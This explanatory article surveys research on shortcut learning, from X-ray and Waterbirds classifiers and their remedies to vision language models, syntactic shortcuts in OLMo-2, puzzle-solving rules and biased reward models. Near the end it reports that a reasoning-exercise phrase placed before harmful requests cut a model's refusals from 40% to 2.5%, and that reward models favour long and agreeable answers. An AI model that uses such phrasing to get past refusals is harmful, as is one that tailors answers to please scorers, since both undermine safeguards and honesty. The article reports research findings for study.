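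Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, dispute this. In their most striking case, they trained 1,800 classifiers to decide whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, using four collections from different hospitals, and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a new hospital. Across the classifiers, accuracy on X-rays from the training hospitals had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on X-rays from the new hospital. But on 55,000 of the new X-rays, or 77%, the correlation was −0.60, meaning that classifiers that did better on X-rays from the training hospitals tended to do worse on these.

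An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that classifier A is more accurate than B at home, and that we test both on 100 X-rays from a new hospital:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on 77 selected X-rays | 60 | 62 |
| Right answers on the other 23 | 20 | 10 |
| Right answers on all 100 | 80 | 72 |

A wins overall because of its large lead on a minority of the X-rays, although it is slightly worse on most of them.

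The researchers found the 55,000 X-rays with a method called OODSelect. It records which X-rays each classifier gets right, gives every X-ray a weight, and adjusts the weights step by step to make the correlation as low as possible for a selection of a given size. A search through so many X-rays might find a negative correlation by chance, so the researchers measured the result on classifiers that weren't used in the search. The correlation was still negative, though weaker, even when those classifiers had different architectures. It stayed strongly positive for random selections of X-rays and was near zero for selections of the X-rays that classifiers most often got wrong, so the difficulty of the images doesn't fully explain the pattern.

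The search doesn't always find such a large selection. When classifiers trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons had to recognise sketches, the largest selection with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images. For Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures, the largest such selection contained about a quarter. The selected bobcat pictures tended to show animals that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while those left out tended to show a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight.

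The chest X-ray result shows that a hospital can't assume that the classifier with the best average is the best choice for most of its patients. Publicity for the study made a stronger claim, which the correlations don't establish. In Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". But a correlation of −0.60 among 1,800 classifiers is a tendency that allows many exceptions, and the worst classifier on a group of patients may still be right about most of them, as A is in the example.

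The selection also doesn't show which cue the classifiers relied on. Salaudeen and colleagues report that classifiers with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest area or certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. A radiologist could use that finding to decide which X-rays to look at first. For the photograph collections, the researchers asked language and vision models to describe what set the selected images apart, but the answers were inconsistent, and a cue that people can't see may have no description. Someone would still have to suspect a particular cue and edit the X-rays to show that it is responsible.

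## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

Once an engineer knows that a classifier relies on roundness, she can give the conflict cases more weight. If she gives each of the 50 conflict cases a weight of 19 when she computes the average loss, together they count as much as the other 950 objects.

Without example weights, the first training step pushed the roundness weight by 0.45 and the elasticity weight by 0.10. With them, the label times roundness is +1 for half of the total example weight and −1 for the other half, so its average is (950 − 950) / 1,900 = 0 and the roundness weight doesn't change. The push on the elasticity weight is still 0.10. After this step, every score is +0.02 or −0.02 with the correct sign, so the classifier gets all 1,000 objects right, which took about 600 steps without example weights. The roundness weight stays at zero in later steps because ordinary objects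 and conflict cases have equal margins, so their pushes keep cancelling.

Reweighting the training examples doesn't help if there are no conflict cases to multiply by 19. Each of the 950 ordinary objects pushes the classifier's two weights in the same direction, five parts roundness to one part elasticity, so counting some objects more than others can't change that ratio.

Weighting can also fail when the classifier can memorize the conflict cases. Giving an object a weight of 19 has the same effect as including 19 copies of it. Very long training leads to the maximum-margin rule, which copying an example doesn't change. So if the classifier has enough columns of noise to memorize the 50 exceptions, it ends up with the same shortcut whether or not the engineer used weights.

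### More birds in the wrong place

Researchers often test remedies on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training birds of each kind appear on the matching background (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*). The proportion is the same as in the 1,000 objects, and a duck on land corresponds to a rubber cube.

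The most direct remedy is to collect more photographs of ducks on land. This works better than giving the existing ones more weight in training, because a network can memorize 50 photographs repeated 19 times more easily than 950 different ones. But someone has to know that the background is the problem, and then find the photographs.

Discarding some of the photographs that show birds against their usual backgrounds takes fewer resources. Dharmasiri and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 40% of the Waterbirds photographs. Worst-group accuracy was 58.2% when they chose the photographs at random and 83.3% when they took equal numbers from the four combinations of bird and background, as far as the supply allowed. The rare combinations could still make up only about an eighth of the photographs, so even partial balance helped a great deal. This method requires labels for both the bird and the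 background in every photograph.

Engineers can also create conflict cases, as Geirhos and colleagues did when they altered the textures in ImageNet pictures so that texture no longer indicated category. *DDB* (2025) uses a program to find the part of a photograph that determines the label, and a diffusion model to generate new pictures. The program sometimes picks the wrong part. For example, when a dog was very small, it could pick another animal in the photograph. In a collection of celebrity portraits, photographs of people in the "not blond" category who were bald or wore hats led to corrupted pictures, which the researchers had to remove.

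### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, changes what training tries to minimize. If *L*₁ to *L*₄ are the average losses in the four groups and *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the groups' shares of the data, ordinary training minimizes

*p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + *p*₃*L*₃ + *p*₄*L*₄,

while Group DRO minimizes the largest of *L*₁, *L*₂, *L*₃ and *L*₄.

Minimising the average loss and minimising the worst-group loss can lead to different rules. After about 60 steps of ordinary training on the objects, roundness contributes 2.7 to the size of a score and elasticity 0.3. The loss is 0.05 on an ordinary object and 2.49 on a conflict case, for an average of 0.17. If we remove roundness and leave elasticity at 0.3, the loss is 0.55 on every object. This raises the average loss from 0.17 to 0.55 but lowers the worst-group loss from 2.49 to 0.55.

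The program trains on all the groups at every step and gives more weight to those with higher losses so far. It needs a group label for every training and validation example.

Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this objective fails by itself in large networks. A network that has memorized its training data has almost no loss in any group, so its worst-group loss is close to zero even if it relies on a shortcut for new examples. They penalized large weights more strongly or stopped training early. Worst-group accuracy then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks, including Waterbirds, while average accuracy stayed high. These results established the method, but they come from datasets with far more exceptions than many hospitals could supply.

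### Using a first classifier's mistakes

Just Train Twice describes a way to look for exceptions to a shortcut without using group labels. An engineer trains one classifier briefly, then trains a second one with more weight on the training examples the first got wrong. If the first classifier has learned a shortcut, its mistakes should mostly be those exceptions.

This works on the objects if she stops training the first classifier after 60 steps. Its mistakes are then exactly the 50 putty balls and rubber cubes, and giving them a weight of 19 cancels the push on roundness. But if she trains it for 1,000 steps, it makes no mistakes and the list is empty. To choose a good stopping point, she needs some examples whose groups she knows.

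Delzer and Bender point out that researchers who introduce a remedy often choose such settings using validation data with plenty of examples from the rare groups. That makes the remedy look easier to use than it is. A list of mistakes may also contain mislabelled examples, and giving those more weight teaches the second classifier wrong answers.

### Repairing a trained network

A network that relies on a shortcut may still compute the intended feature, so retraining only its final layer can remove most of the extra errors, as Tsoy and Konstantinov found. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) also keeps the earlier layers fixed and retrains the last one, using a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. Only that set needs group labels. With a balanced set a quarter the size of the training data, DFR's results were similar to Group DRO's.

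The balanced set should contain only examples the network has not trained on, and the rarest group limits its size. If an engineer has eight images of ducks on land, she can use only eight images from each of the other groups.

Another approach constrains which features an answer may depend on. Right for the Right Reasons adds a penalty to the loss when an explanation highlights a region that the user has marked as irrelevant. For Waterbirds, the user could mark the background. For a putty ball, marking regions would not help, because the outline and the material occupy the same region.

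Two related methods look for the cue inside the network instead. They compare the network's internal responses to images in the same category with and without the cue, and treat the difference as the cue's direction. They need only a representative sample of images labeled as having the cue or not.

- Projection (P-ClArC) gives every image the same value along that direction. In the bouncing example, it would set roundness to −1, the value for objects that aren't round. After 60 steps of training, elastic objects would then score −2.4 and the rest −3.0. The scores still differ, but all are negative, so the classifier needs some further training before it can use the difference.
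- A sensitivity penalty (RR-ClArC) leaves the responses alone and adds a term to the loss that grows when the score changes along the cue's direction. For the linear bouncing classifier, this amounts to a penalty on the square of the roundness weight.

Both assume that the cue and the intended feature lie in different directions. If a network represents them together, removing one damages the other.

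Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, use explanations without asking anyone which cues are bad. Their method finds the parts of an image whose removal would push the network towards a competing category, for instance from "goose" to "coot". It blurs or fills in those parts and trains the network on the altered image with its original label, so the network has to learn from what remains. They report accuracy gains of 5.70% on ImageNet and 18.04% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renderings of the same kinds of object. The method should make a network less dependent on any single cue, good or bad, but these overall scores don't measure how accuracy changed for the rarest groups.

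### The same test for five methods

Researchers who propose a remedy usually choose the data, network and settings used to test it. Independent comparisons have given mixed results, and some have found that ordinary training works as well as the remedies. Delzer and Bender's April 2026 study is useful because it applied five methods to the same faulty classifiers. It isn't fully independent, since Bender helped devise the method that ranked first.

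Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) creates training examples that break the misleading pattern. A diffusion model alters a training image until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. Suppose a classifier switches to "does not bounce" when a rubber ball becomes a rubber cube. The teacher judges that the cube still bounces, so CFKD adds the new image to the training data with the label "bounces" and retrains the classifier. CFKD needs no group labels, and it can work even when the original data contain no exceptions to the pattern.

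The researchers used five sources of images. In artificial pictures, the classifier had to judge the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut was the brightness of the background. In celebrity portraits, it had to recognise either smiles, with the strength of a watermark as the shortcut, or blond hair, with gender as the shortcut. In breast cancer slides, the colour of the image showed which hospital it came from. In images of ovarian follicles, the follicle's size was linked to its stage of growth.

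Each source except the follicles supplied two datasets of 1,000 images, which made nine datasets with the follicles included. One of the two had groups of 490, 10, 10 and 490 images, which made the correlation even stronger than in the 1,000 objects. The other had groups of 250, 250, 490 and 10. The researchers set aside a fifth of the images for validation, which left each group of 10 with eight training images and two validation images.

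The table gives averages over the nine datasets, calculated from the published results. The third column averages the accuracies of the four groups, so each group counts equally, unlike in ordinary average accuracy, which the common groups dominate.

| Method | What it needs | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | nothing | 65% | 22% |
| Last layer only (DFR) | group labels for a balanced set | 69% | 36% |
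| Group DRO | group labels for all images | 71% | 48% |
| Projection (P-ClArC) | cue labels for a sample | 75% | 48% |
| Sensitivity penalty (RR-ClArC) | cue labels for a sample | 79% | 61% |
| Manufactured conflict cases (CFKD) | a teacher and a diffusion model | 84% | 63% |

CFKD had the highest average over groups on six of the nine datasets and came second on two. But its teacher was another network, trained on a balanced version of the data without the shortcut. The other methods were given correct group labels but no such teacher. An engineer would have to replace that network with an expert who can judge altered images reliably.

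The study also tested DFR and Group DRO under unfavorable conditions. The researchers applied Group DRO to networks that had already finished training, although engineers normally use it from the start. They gave DFR no new images, so it retrained the last layer on 32 images that the network usually classified perfectly already. With almost no error left to correct, retraining often changed little. On the artificial dataset with the stronger correlation, worst-group accuracy rose only from 1.8% to 4.8%. On the follicle dataset, DFR had 93 images per group, some of which the network still misclassified, and retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, the best result of any method on that dataset.

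Each rare group had only two validation images, so luck influenced the choice of settings for every method that relied on those images. This hurt the sensitivity penalty most because it has many settings and small changes to them had large effects.

The researchers then repeated the test, replacing the correct group labels with labels from SpRAy, the tool that groups similar heatmaps. SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, mostly after the researchers had sorted the images by eye. For the smiling portraits, only 20% of the images it placed in one rare group belonged there. With SpRAy's labels, the sensitivity penalty made the follicle classifier worse than it was without correction (68.8% against 72.5%, averaged over groups). Projection still improved all five classifiers, though sometimes only slightly.

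CFKD failed on one of the two cancer datasets. Average accuracy across groups stayed at 75.4%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not find out why, because only a specialist could say whether the altered tissue looked right. CFKD also needed the most computing. Projection took a minute or two of further training, while Group DRO took hundreds of passes through the data but never more than two hours.

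This ranking applies best under the study's conditions: one known shortcut, two categories, one type of small network and very few exceptions. Someone with hundreds of exceptions might do well with the simpler methods.

### Which examples to leave out

Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, propose removing a small number of the most difficult training examples. According to NC State's *New Technique Overcomes Spurious Correlations Problem in AI*, Kim suspects that these examples are noisy or ambiguous and force a network to rely on irrelevant information. The article gives the example of a network that identifies dogs by their collars. If a dog is barely visible but its collar is clear, the network can reduce its error on that photograph only by using the collar.

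Mulchandani and Kim found that networks learned shortcuts mainly from a handful of the examples that contained the cue. Their method finds small subsets that include these examples, even when nobody knows what the cue is. They argue that earlier studies focused on very strong shortcuts, such as a cue present in 97% of a category, and they claim the best results so far on these. They also argue that weaker shortcuts are harder to detect and can still be disastrous. Delzer and Bender didn't include the method in their comparison.

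Removing the hardest of the 1,000 objects would be a mistake. EL2N, a common measure of difficulty, is the distance between the classifier's probabilities and the right answer. After 60 steps, it is 1.30 for a putty ball and 0.07 for a rubber ball. The 50 hardest objects are therefore the 50 conflict cases, and without them the classifier cannot learn that roundness is unreliable. Keeping only the 100 hardest objects would leave 50 conflict cases and 50 ordinary ones, which would cancel the push on roundness as the weights did.

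The effect of training on a hard example depends on why it is hard. If a rubber ball is hard to classify because its elasticity is difficult to see in a dim photograph, training on it leads the classifier to use roundness instead. A putty ball is hard because the classifier already uses roundness, so training on it leads the classifier to stop using that feature.

Dharmasiri and colleagues tested selecting training examples by difficulty on ten datasets with known shortcuts. The table shows worst-group accuracy on four of these datasets after training on 40% of the examples in each, with difficulty measured by EL2N.

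| Dataset | Random | Balanced by group | Hardest | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| MetaShift (animals and backgrounds) | 73.8% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 58.6% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 77.4% | 72.0% | 63.0% | 43.2% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 58.9% | 71.1% | 38.3% | 79.0% |

On Waterbirds, the hardest photographs gave a much better result than a random selection, and choosing them required no group labels. On CelebA the order was reversed, and the easiest photographs did best. An engineer who doesn't know the shortcuts in her data can't tell whether hard or easy examples will work better unless she has enough labelled exceptions to measure the result.

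The size of the selection also matters. Keeping the hardest examples helped on Waterbirds only when the researchers kept more than about 10% of the data, and on MetaShift only above about 40%. Smaller selections contained relatively many exceptions but still gave poor worst-group accuracy. To find out why, the researchers took the same number of examples from each group and varied only their difficulty. On Waterbirds and a set of car photographs, the hardest examples from each group worked no better than random ones, and sometimes worse. The hardest examples often have wrong labels or are too unusual to learn from. Leaving out the hardest 3% sometimes helped with very small selections, but no rule worked in every case.

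Engineers also prune data to save computation, which can introduce a problem that the full dataset didn't have. *DROP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) reports that existing pruning methods can produce highly biased classifiers. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) notes that choosing a subset that better represents the exceptions may require group labels, which engineers typically lack.

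Once a network has been trained, deleting the examples that taught it a shortcut may not help. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) describes networks that had learned a shortcut from a few examples. The researchers deleted those examples and trained the networks for another 70 passes through the remaining data, the same number as in the original training. On all three datasets, the networks relied on the shortcut about as much as before. A second deletion method, which estimates how the examples had influenced the network, did no better.

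Researchers can also prune the network instead of the data. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) looks for a part of the network that relies less on the shortcut. It clusters examples that the network treats as similar, then trains this part of the network to treat examples with the same label alike, even across clusters. It needs no group labels. On CelebA, the best results came from removing 40 to 50% of the network's weights. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% were removed, after which both average and worst-group accuracy fell.

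### When another shortcut takes over

Weighting the conflict cases makes every property of those cases more important, including accidental ones. Suppose all 25 rubber cubes are bright red and all 25 putty balls are grey, while about half the ordinary objects of each kind are red. Red then agrees with bouncing for 525 of the 1,000 objects, and the first push on colour is a negligible 0.025. With a weight of 19 on the conflict cases, the push is 0.25, ten times as large and more than twice the push on elasticity. After one step, the classifier has stopped using roundness, but it wrongly predicts that a grey rubber ball won't bounce. It would have got that ball right without the weights.

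Real collections contain accidental correlations, which are more likely in small groups. In Delzer and Bender's selection of cancer slides, a black bar covered part of a few images from one hospital, and all of those images showed healthy tissue. In their selection of portraits, hair colour appeared to correlate with background colour.

Dharmasiri and colleagues used three versions of a car photograph collection from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, a 2023 paper by Li and colleagues that argues that reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on others. Balancing the groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.0% with a misleading background, 61.6% with a misleading object beside the car, and 50.4% with both. A random selection gave 16.8% with both. Part of the drop from one cue to two probably comes from the scoring, because two cues divide the photographs into more groups, and the worst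 of many groups tends to be worse than the worst of a few. Still, balancing only the backgrounds does not protect against misleading objects.

The risk is greatest for methods that need a list of cues, since they don't address any cue that isn't on the list. CFKD can in principle correct several shortcuts at once, because it alters each image in several ways and the teacher judges each alteration, but Delzer and Bender tested it with only one intended shortcut at a time.

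### What the cue was worth

Even a perfect repair can lower average accuracy if the cue improved predictions. In the earlier example, the best judgement of elasticity from a photograph was right for 90% of the objects, while roundness was right for 95%. If the elasticity judgement is equally accurate in all four groups, replacing the roundness rule with the elasticity rule raises worst-group accuracy from 0% to 90% but lowers average accuracy from 95% to 90%.

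Whether this is a good trade depends partly on how common the conflict cases will be. Roundness is more accurate on average as long as they make up less than 10% of the objects. An engineer might still prefer elasticity if mistakes on putty balls are especially serious, or if she expects putty balls to become more common.

Some non-causal cues are stable enough to keep. Removing all of them would discard the lasting link between tides and bright nights that Bell and Wang describe. Projection can also discard useful cues when there are more than two categories, because it removes a cue for all of them. For example, a blue background may be a shortcut for aeroplanes but part of what the designers want a classifier to recognise as open sea.

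A remedy can cause a large drop in performance. When Zech and colleagues equalized the pneumonia rates at their two hospitals, their networks' AUC on new X-rays from those hospitals was 0.16 lower than with the most unequal rates, though it appeared to be higher on X-rays from Indiana.

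## Do the large models of 2025 and 2026 still take shortcuts?

Most of the remedies so far repair a classifier that learned from a limited set of labelled examples. A remaining question is whether the problem goes away with enough data. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from a sizeable part of the text on the web, and vision language models, which accept pictures as well as text, also learn from huge numbers of images. These models aren't strictly classifiers, because they write free text instead of choosing from a fixed list. But a model that has to answer yes or no to "Is there a bird in this picture?" is doing a classifier's job, so researchers can test it for shortcuts in the same way.

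### What more data can and cannot change

Suppose we collect a million objects from the same source instead of 1,000. Conflict cases still make up 5% of them, and the first training step still pushes the roundness weight by 0.45 and the elasticity weight by 0.10. The larger collection does help, because 50,000 conflict cases are much harder for a network to memorize than 50.

A collection that large probably also draws on new sources, such as potteries full of clay balls. The first push on roundness drops to 0.30 when 20% of the objects are conflict cases and to zero when half are. A larger share of conflict cases is the main reason to expect models trained on the web to rely less on shortcuts, since the web has pictures of cows on nearly every kind of ground.

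Some links hold almost everywhere, though. Nearly every picture of a whole chicken shows a bird with two legs, so a model can learn to answer "two" without counting. This is like training only on the 950 objects left after removing the conflict cases. Adding a billion more objects of the same kind would not correct the classifier.

Sagawa and colleagues found that enlarging an already oversized network could increase its errors on minority groups. Vision models trained on captions, however, did far better on the animal anagrams than a similar model trained on labels. This shows that they can use global shape, but not that they will when an easier cue is available.

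### Hydrants without streets, and streets without hydrants

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision language models recognise objects partly by what usually surrounds them. For each kind of object, a language model proposes 32 things that often appear nearby, such as a road for a fire hydrant, and further questions remove unsuitable ones. For each remaining thing, an object detector then ranks a large collection of photographs by how confidently it finds that thing.

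The researchers take the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of a ranking and ask the model under test, in three wordings, whether the target object is present. They do this once with photographs that contain the object, to count misses, and once with photographs that don't, to count false reports. For each object, they keep the cue that makes the largest difference.

The table shows how often five models reported an object as present in photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Qwen3.5-9B dates from 2026 and the other four from 2024.

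| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, without cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

All five models missed an object more often when the things that usually appear with it were absent, and more often reported an object that wasn't there when those things were present. For example, a bird feeder often led LLaVA to report a bird that wasn't there.

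Qwen3.5 has the smallest differences here, but on a set of 100 ImageNet categories, removing the cue lowered its accuracy by 13.8 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for the older Qwen2-VL. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using these figures to compare models directly, since the method looks for a strong cue for each model and not necessarily the strongest one.

Keeping the largest of many differences also exaggerates the effect, because some cues will look important by luck. The researchers compared their results with a random baseline and concluded that luck doesn't explain them. A harder problem is that they selected photographs instead of editing them. A hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller or partly hidden, so the missing road isn't the only possible reason for a miss. False reports are better evidence, because an absent hydrant can't be hard to see. (Some photographs do contain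 objects that nobody labelled, and the researchers left out three categories where this happened often.)

They also tried warning the models which cue was most misleading. With the warning, Qwen2-VL's false reports when the cue was present fell from 9.5% to 4.8%, but the share of objects it missed when their cue was absent rose from 8.1% to 11.1%. The warning reduced "yes" answers in every condition, so the drop in false reports does not show that the answers had come to depend on the object.

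Part of a vision language model's dependence on the cue arises in its image encoder, the network that turns a picture into lists of numbers before the language model processes it. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on those numbers alone and found a difference of about 6 points between photographs with and without the cue, similar to the difference for the complete Qwen2-VL.

### Counting the legs of a five-legged puma

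The strongest correlations on the web need a different test, because almost no photographs contradict them. Vo, Dang and colleagues therefore made their own conflict cases for *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025). They had an image generator draw well-known animals and add one leg to each, then discarded any picture in which the extra leg wasn't clear. This left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals.

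Researchers showed five models from 2025 altered pictures of animals and asked how many legs each animal had. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never gave the right number. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 0.18% of the time, o3 0.92% and GPT-4.1 9.52%. All five had answered every question correctly on unaltered pictures of familiar subjects.

Bad counting alone probably doesn't explain such low scores, because the models usually gave the familiar number, such as four legs for a mammal. Across seven kinds of altered picture, including logos with an extra stripe and chessboards with a missing row, accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of all answers were the familiar number. Simple miscounting would have produced more varied wrong answers. The models also did badly when they didn't have to count. Asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", they were right about only 25.11%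 of the altered pictures, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and cut the share of familiar answers from 75.70% to 35.12%. So the background accounts for some of the effect, as in SpurLens, but most answers were still wrong.

Information about the extra leg was probably available to these systems. Vo and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of image encoders, and it got the number of legs right 95.26% of the time. They suggest that the language model's prior knowledge may interfere with this information later.

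One could defend some of the models' answers as sensible. In a real photograph, a fifth leg is more likely to belong to a second puma than to the first, and someone who can't see the legs clearly will do better by relying on how many legs pumas have. Roundness was also the better guide when elasticity was hard to judge from a photograph. This defence is weaker for another of the seven tests, in which the researchers drew a grid where the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, changed one cell, and asked about that cell. Accuracy was 22.44%, and over half of the wrong answers followed the pattern of the neighbouring cells, even though no fact about the world makes that pattern a better guide than the marks in the cell.

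People make such mistakes too. With limited time to look, they scored between about 45% and 96% on these pictures.

In Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, the two model families where the researchers compared sizes, the larger versions tended to do worse and gave the familiar answer about 1.26 times as often as the smaller ones. The researchers also tested longer reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning grew longer, then fell as it grew longer still. Telling the models to double-check their answers made little difference. Models trained specifically to count did better, averaging 36.02%.

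GPT-5 and Grok-4, both also from 2025, gave similarly biased answers. The study includes no model from 2026, so its figures don't show how the newest models perform. *CounterCount* (2026) is a newer test of how prior knowledge biases such models' counts.

### When the grammar gives the answer

Language models were known to have problems with sentence structure well before this. In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published HANS, which tests whether models rely on superficial patterns, such as shared words, when judging whether one sentence follows from another. A model that relies on shared words would wrongly judge that "the judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "the judge was thanked by the lawyer".

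Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, looked for a subtler pattern in newer models. Questions about one subject often share a grammatical form. Many questions about geography, such as "Where is Paris located?", have an adverb, a verb, a name and a participle, in that order. A model could learn to answer questions of this form with the name of a country. In the researchers' example, a model answered "France" to the meaningless question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has nearly the same form.

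In a controlled experiment, researchers trained three versions of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 sentences about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own grammatical pattern. They then tested the models on sentences with the usual pattern for a fact and on sentences with a pattern borrowed from another subject. For instance, a fact about a country might appear in the pattern that the training data used only for musical genres.

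These are the results for the largest version, which has 13 billion adjustable numbers.

| Wording of the test sentence | Usual pattern | Borrowed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Key words replaced by antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words of the same grammatical type | 13% | 24% |
| Reworded with different grammar | 84% | 50% |

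Antonyms reverse or destroy the meaning of the sentence, yet the model gave the original answer as often with them as with synonyms. If it had only memorized that Paris goes with France, the borrowed patterns shouldn't have mattered so much. Grammar alone was not enough either, since the model mostly failed with random words.

A larger model did not solve the problem. When the wording came from training, the borrowed pattern lowered accuracy by 51 percentage points in the version with 1 billion parameters, 41 points in the 7 billion version, and 54 points in the 13 billion version.

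In this experiment, each kind of fact came with a single pattern, so the training data contained no conflict cases. The experiment shows that a language model can learn the shortcut, but not how often ordinary training teaches it. To investigate that, Shaib and colleagues tested models on questions from FlanV2, a widely used collection in which each task has its own set of sentence templates. In one task, judging the mood of short messages, they replaced words with synonyms. OLMo-2's accuracy was then 85% with templates they counted as belonging to the task and 48% with other templates. GPT-4o's was 69% and 36%.

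This second experiment is weaker than it looks. The researchers couldn't see which templates a model associated with a question, so they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and as foreign if it didn't. A model that was sensitive to wording for any reason would do worse on the foreign templates, because they were chosen for its wrong answers. Even on the familiar templates, OLMo-2 scored only 46% with antonyms and 15% with random words, which looks more like reliance on particular words than on grammar. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative, because nobody outside the companies knows whether those models were trained on FlanV2. They did not test any reasoning models.

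The shortcut may matter most when a model has to decide whether to answer. Chatbots learn from training examples to refuse harmful requests, but some kinds of example, such as step-by-step reasoning exercises, contain no refusals. When the researchers put a phrase typical of those exercises before 1,000 harmful requests, OLMo-2's refusal rate fell from 40% to 2.5%. A phrase typical of mathematics exercises raised it to 48%, so the effect depends on the phrase and not just on adding words.

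### Right answers to puzzles, with the rule written out

A language model, unlike an image classifier, can state the rule behind its answer. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used these stated rules to look for wrong reasons behind right answers.

Their test, ConceptARC, has 480 visual puzzles. Each shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that GPT-4 solved 25% of them and people solved 91%. Beger and colleagues counted only first attempts and found that people solved 73%.

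The researchers gave the puzzles to three reasoning models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. The models received each grid as rows of numbers, with a code from 0 to 9 for each colour. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that didn't fit the examples.

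In one puzzle, the colours are coded as numbers and the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the codes that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. In a row coded 2, 5, 7, every code occurs once and the second smallest is 5, which is also in the middle. If two colours are swapped to give 5, 2, 7, the middle is 2 but Claude's rule still returns 5. The rule is a shortcut because it fits the examples but relies on the numerical order of codes that were supposed to be arbitrary labels.

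| | Puzzles solved | Right answers with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

By the usual measure o3 was slightly better than people, but it more often got there by a rule that the designers hadn't meant.

The human figure is uncertain because, for about 19% of people's right answers, the rule they gave was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those answers came from unintended rules, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the true gap could be noticeably smaller than the table suggests. People also saw coloured pictures, so they had no codes to sort. Nobody has tested whether they would take the same shortcuts when working from numbers.

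The rule a model states may also differ from whatever produced its grid. Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked. A match is reassuring when the rule gives an unusual grid, but in the puzzle about the middle colour both rules give the same grid, so a match doesn't show which rule the model used.

When the models received the puzzles as pictures, the best of them, o3, solved 29.2%, but 40.0% of its rules captured the intended idea. Counting only right answers would therefore overestimate o3's grasp of the puzzles when they were given as numbers and underestimate it when they were given as pictures. Beger and colleagues did not test later models.

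### Scorers that reward agreement

After developers train a chatbot on web text, they have people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a classifier of sorts, since it sorts answers into better and worse. It learns from far fewer examples than the chatbot did, and those examples contain correlations of their own. For instance, people tend to prefer longer answers and often prefer answers that agree with them.

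Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested a 2023 reward model built on the language model DeBERTa and four newer ones that ranked at or near the top of a standard comparison. To measure the effect of length, they wrote three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a correct answer, a wrong answer, and a padded version of the correct answer. These averaged 171, 184 and 477 words. A reward model that judges by correctness should prefer each correct answer to the wrong one equally often.

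DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was short but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several of the newer models did the opposite, choosing a wrong answer more often when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected.

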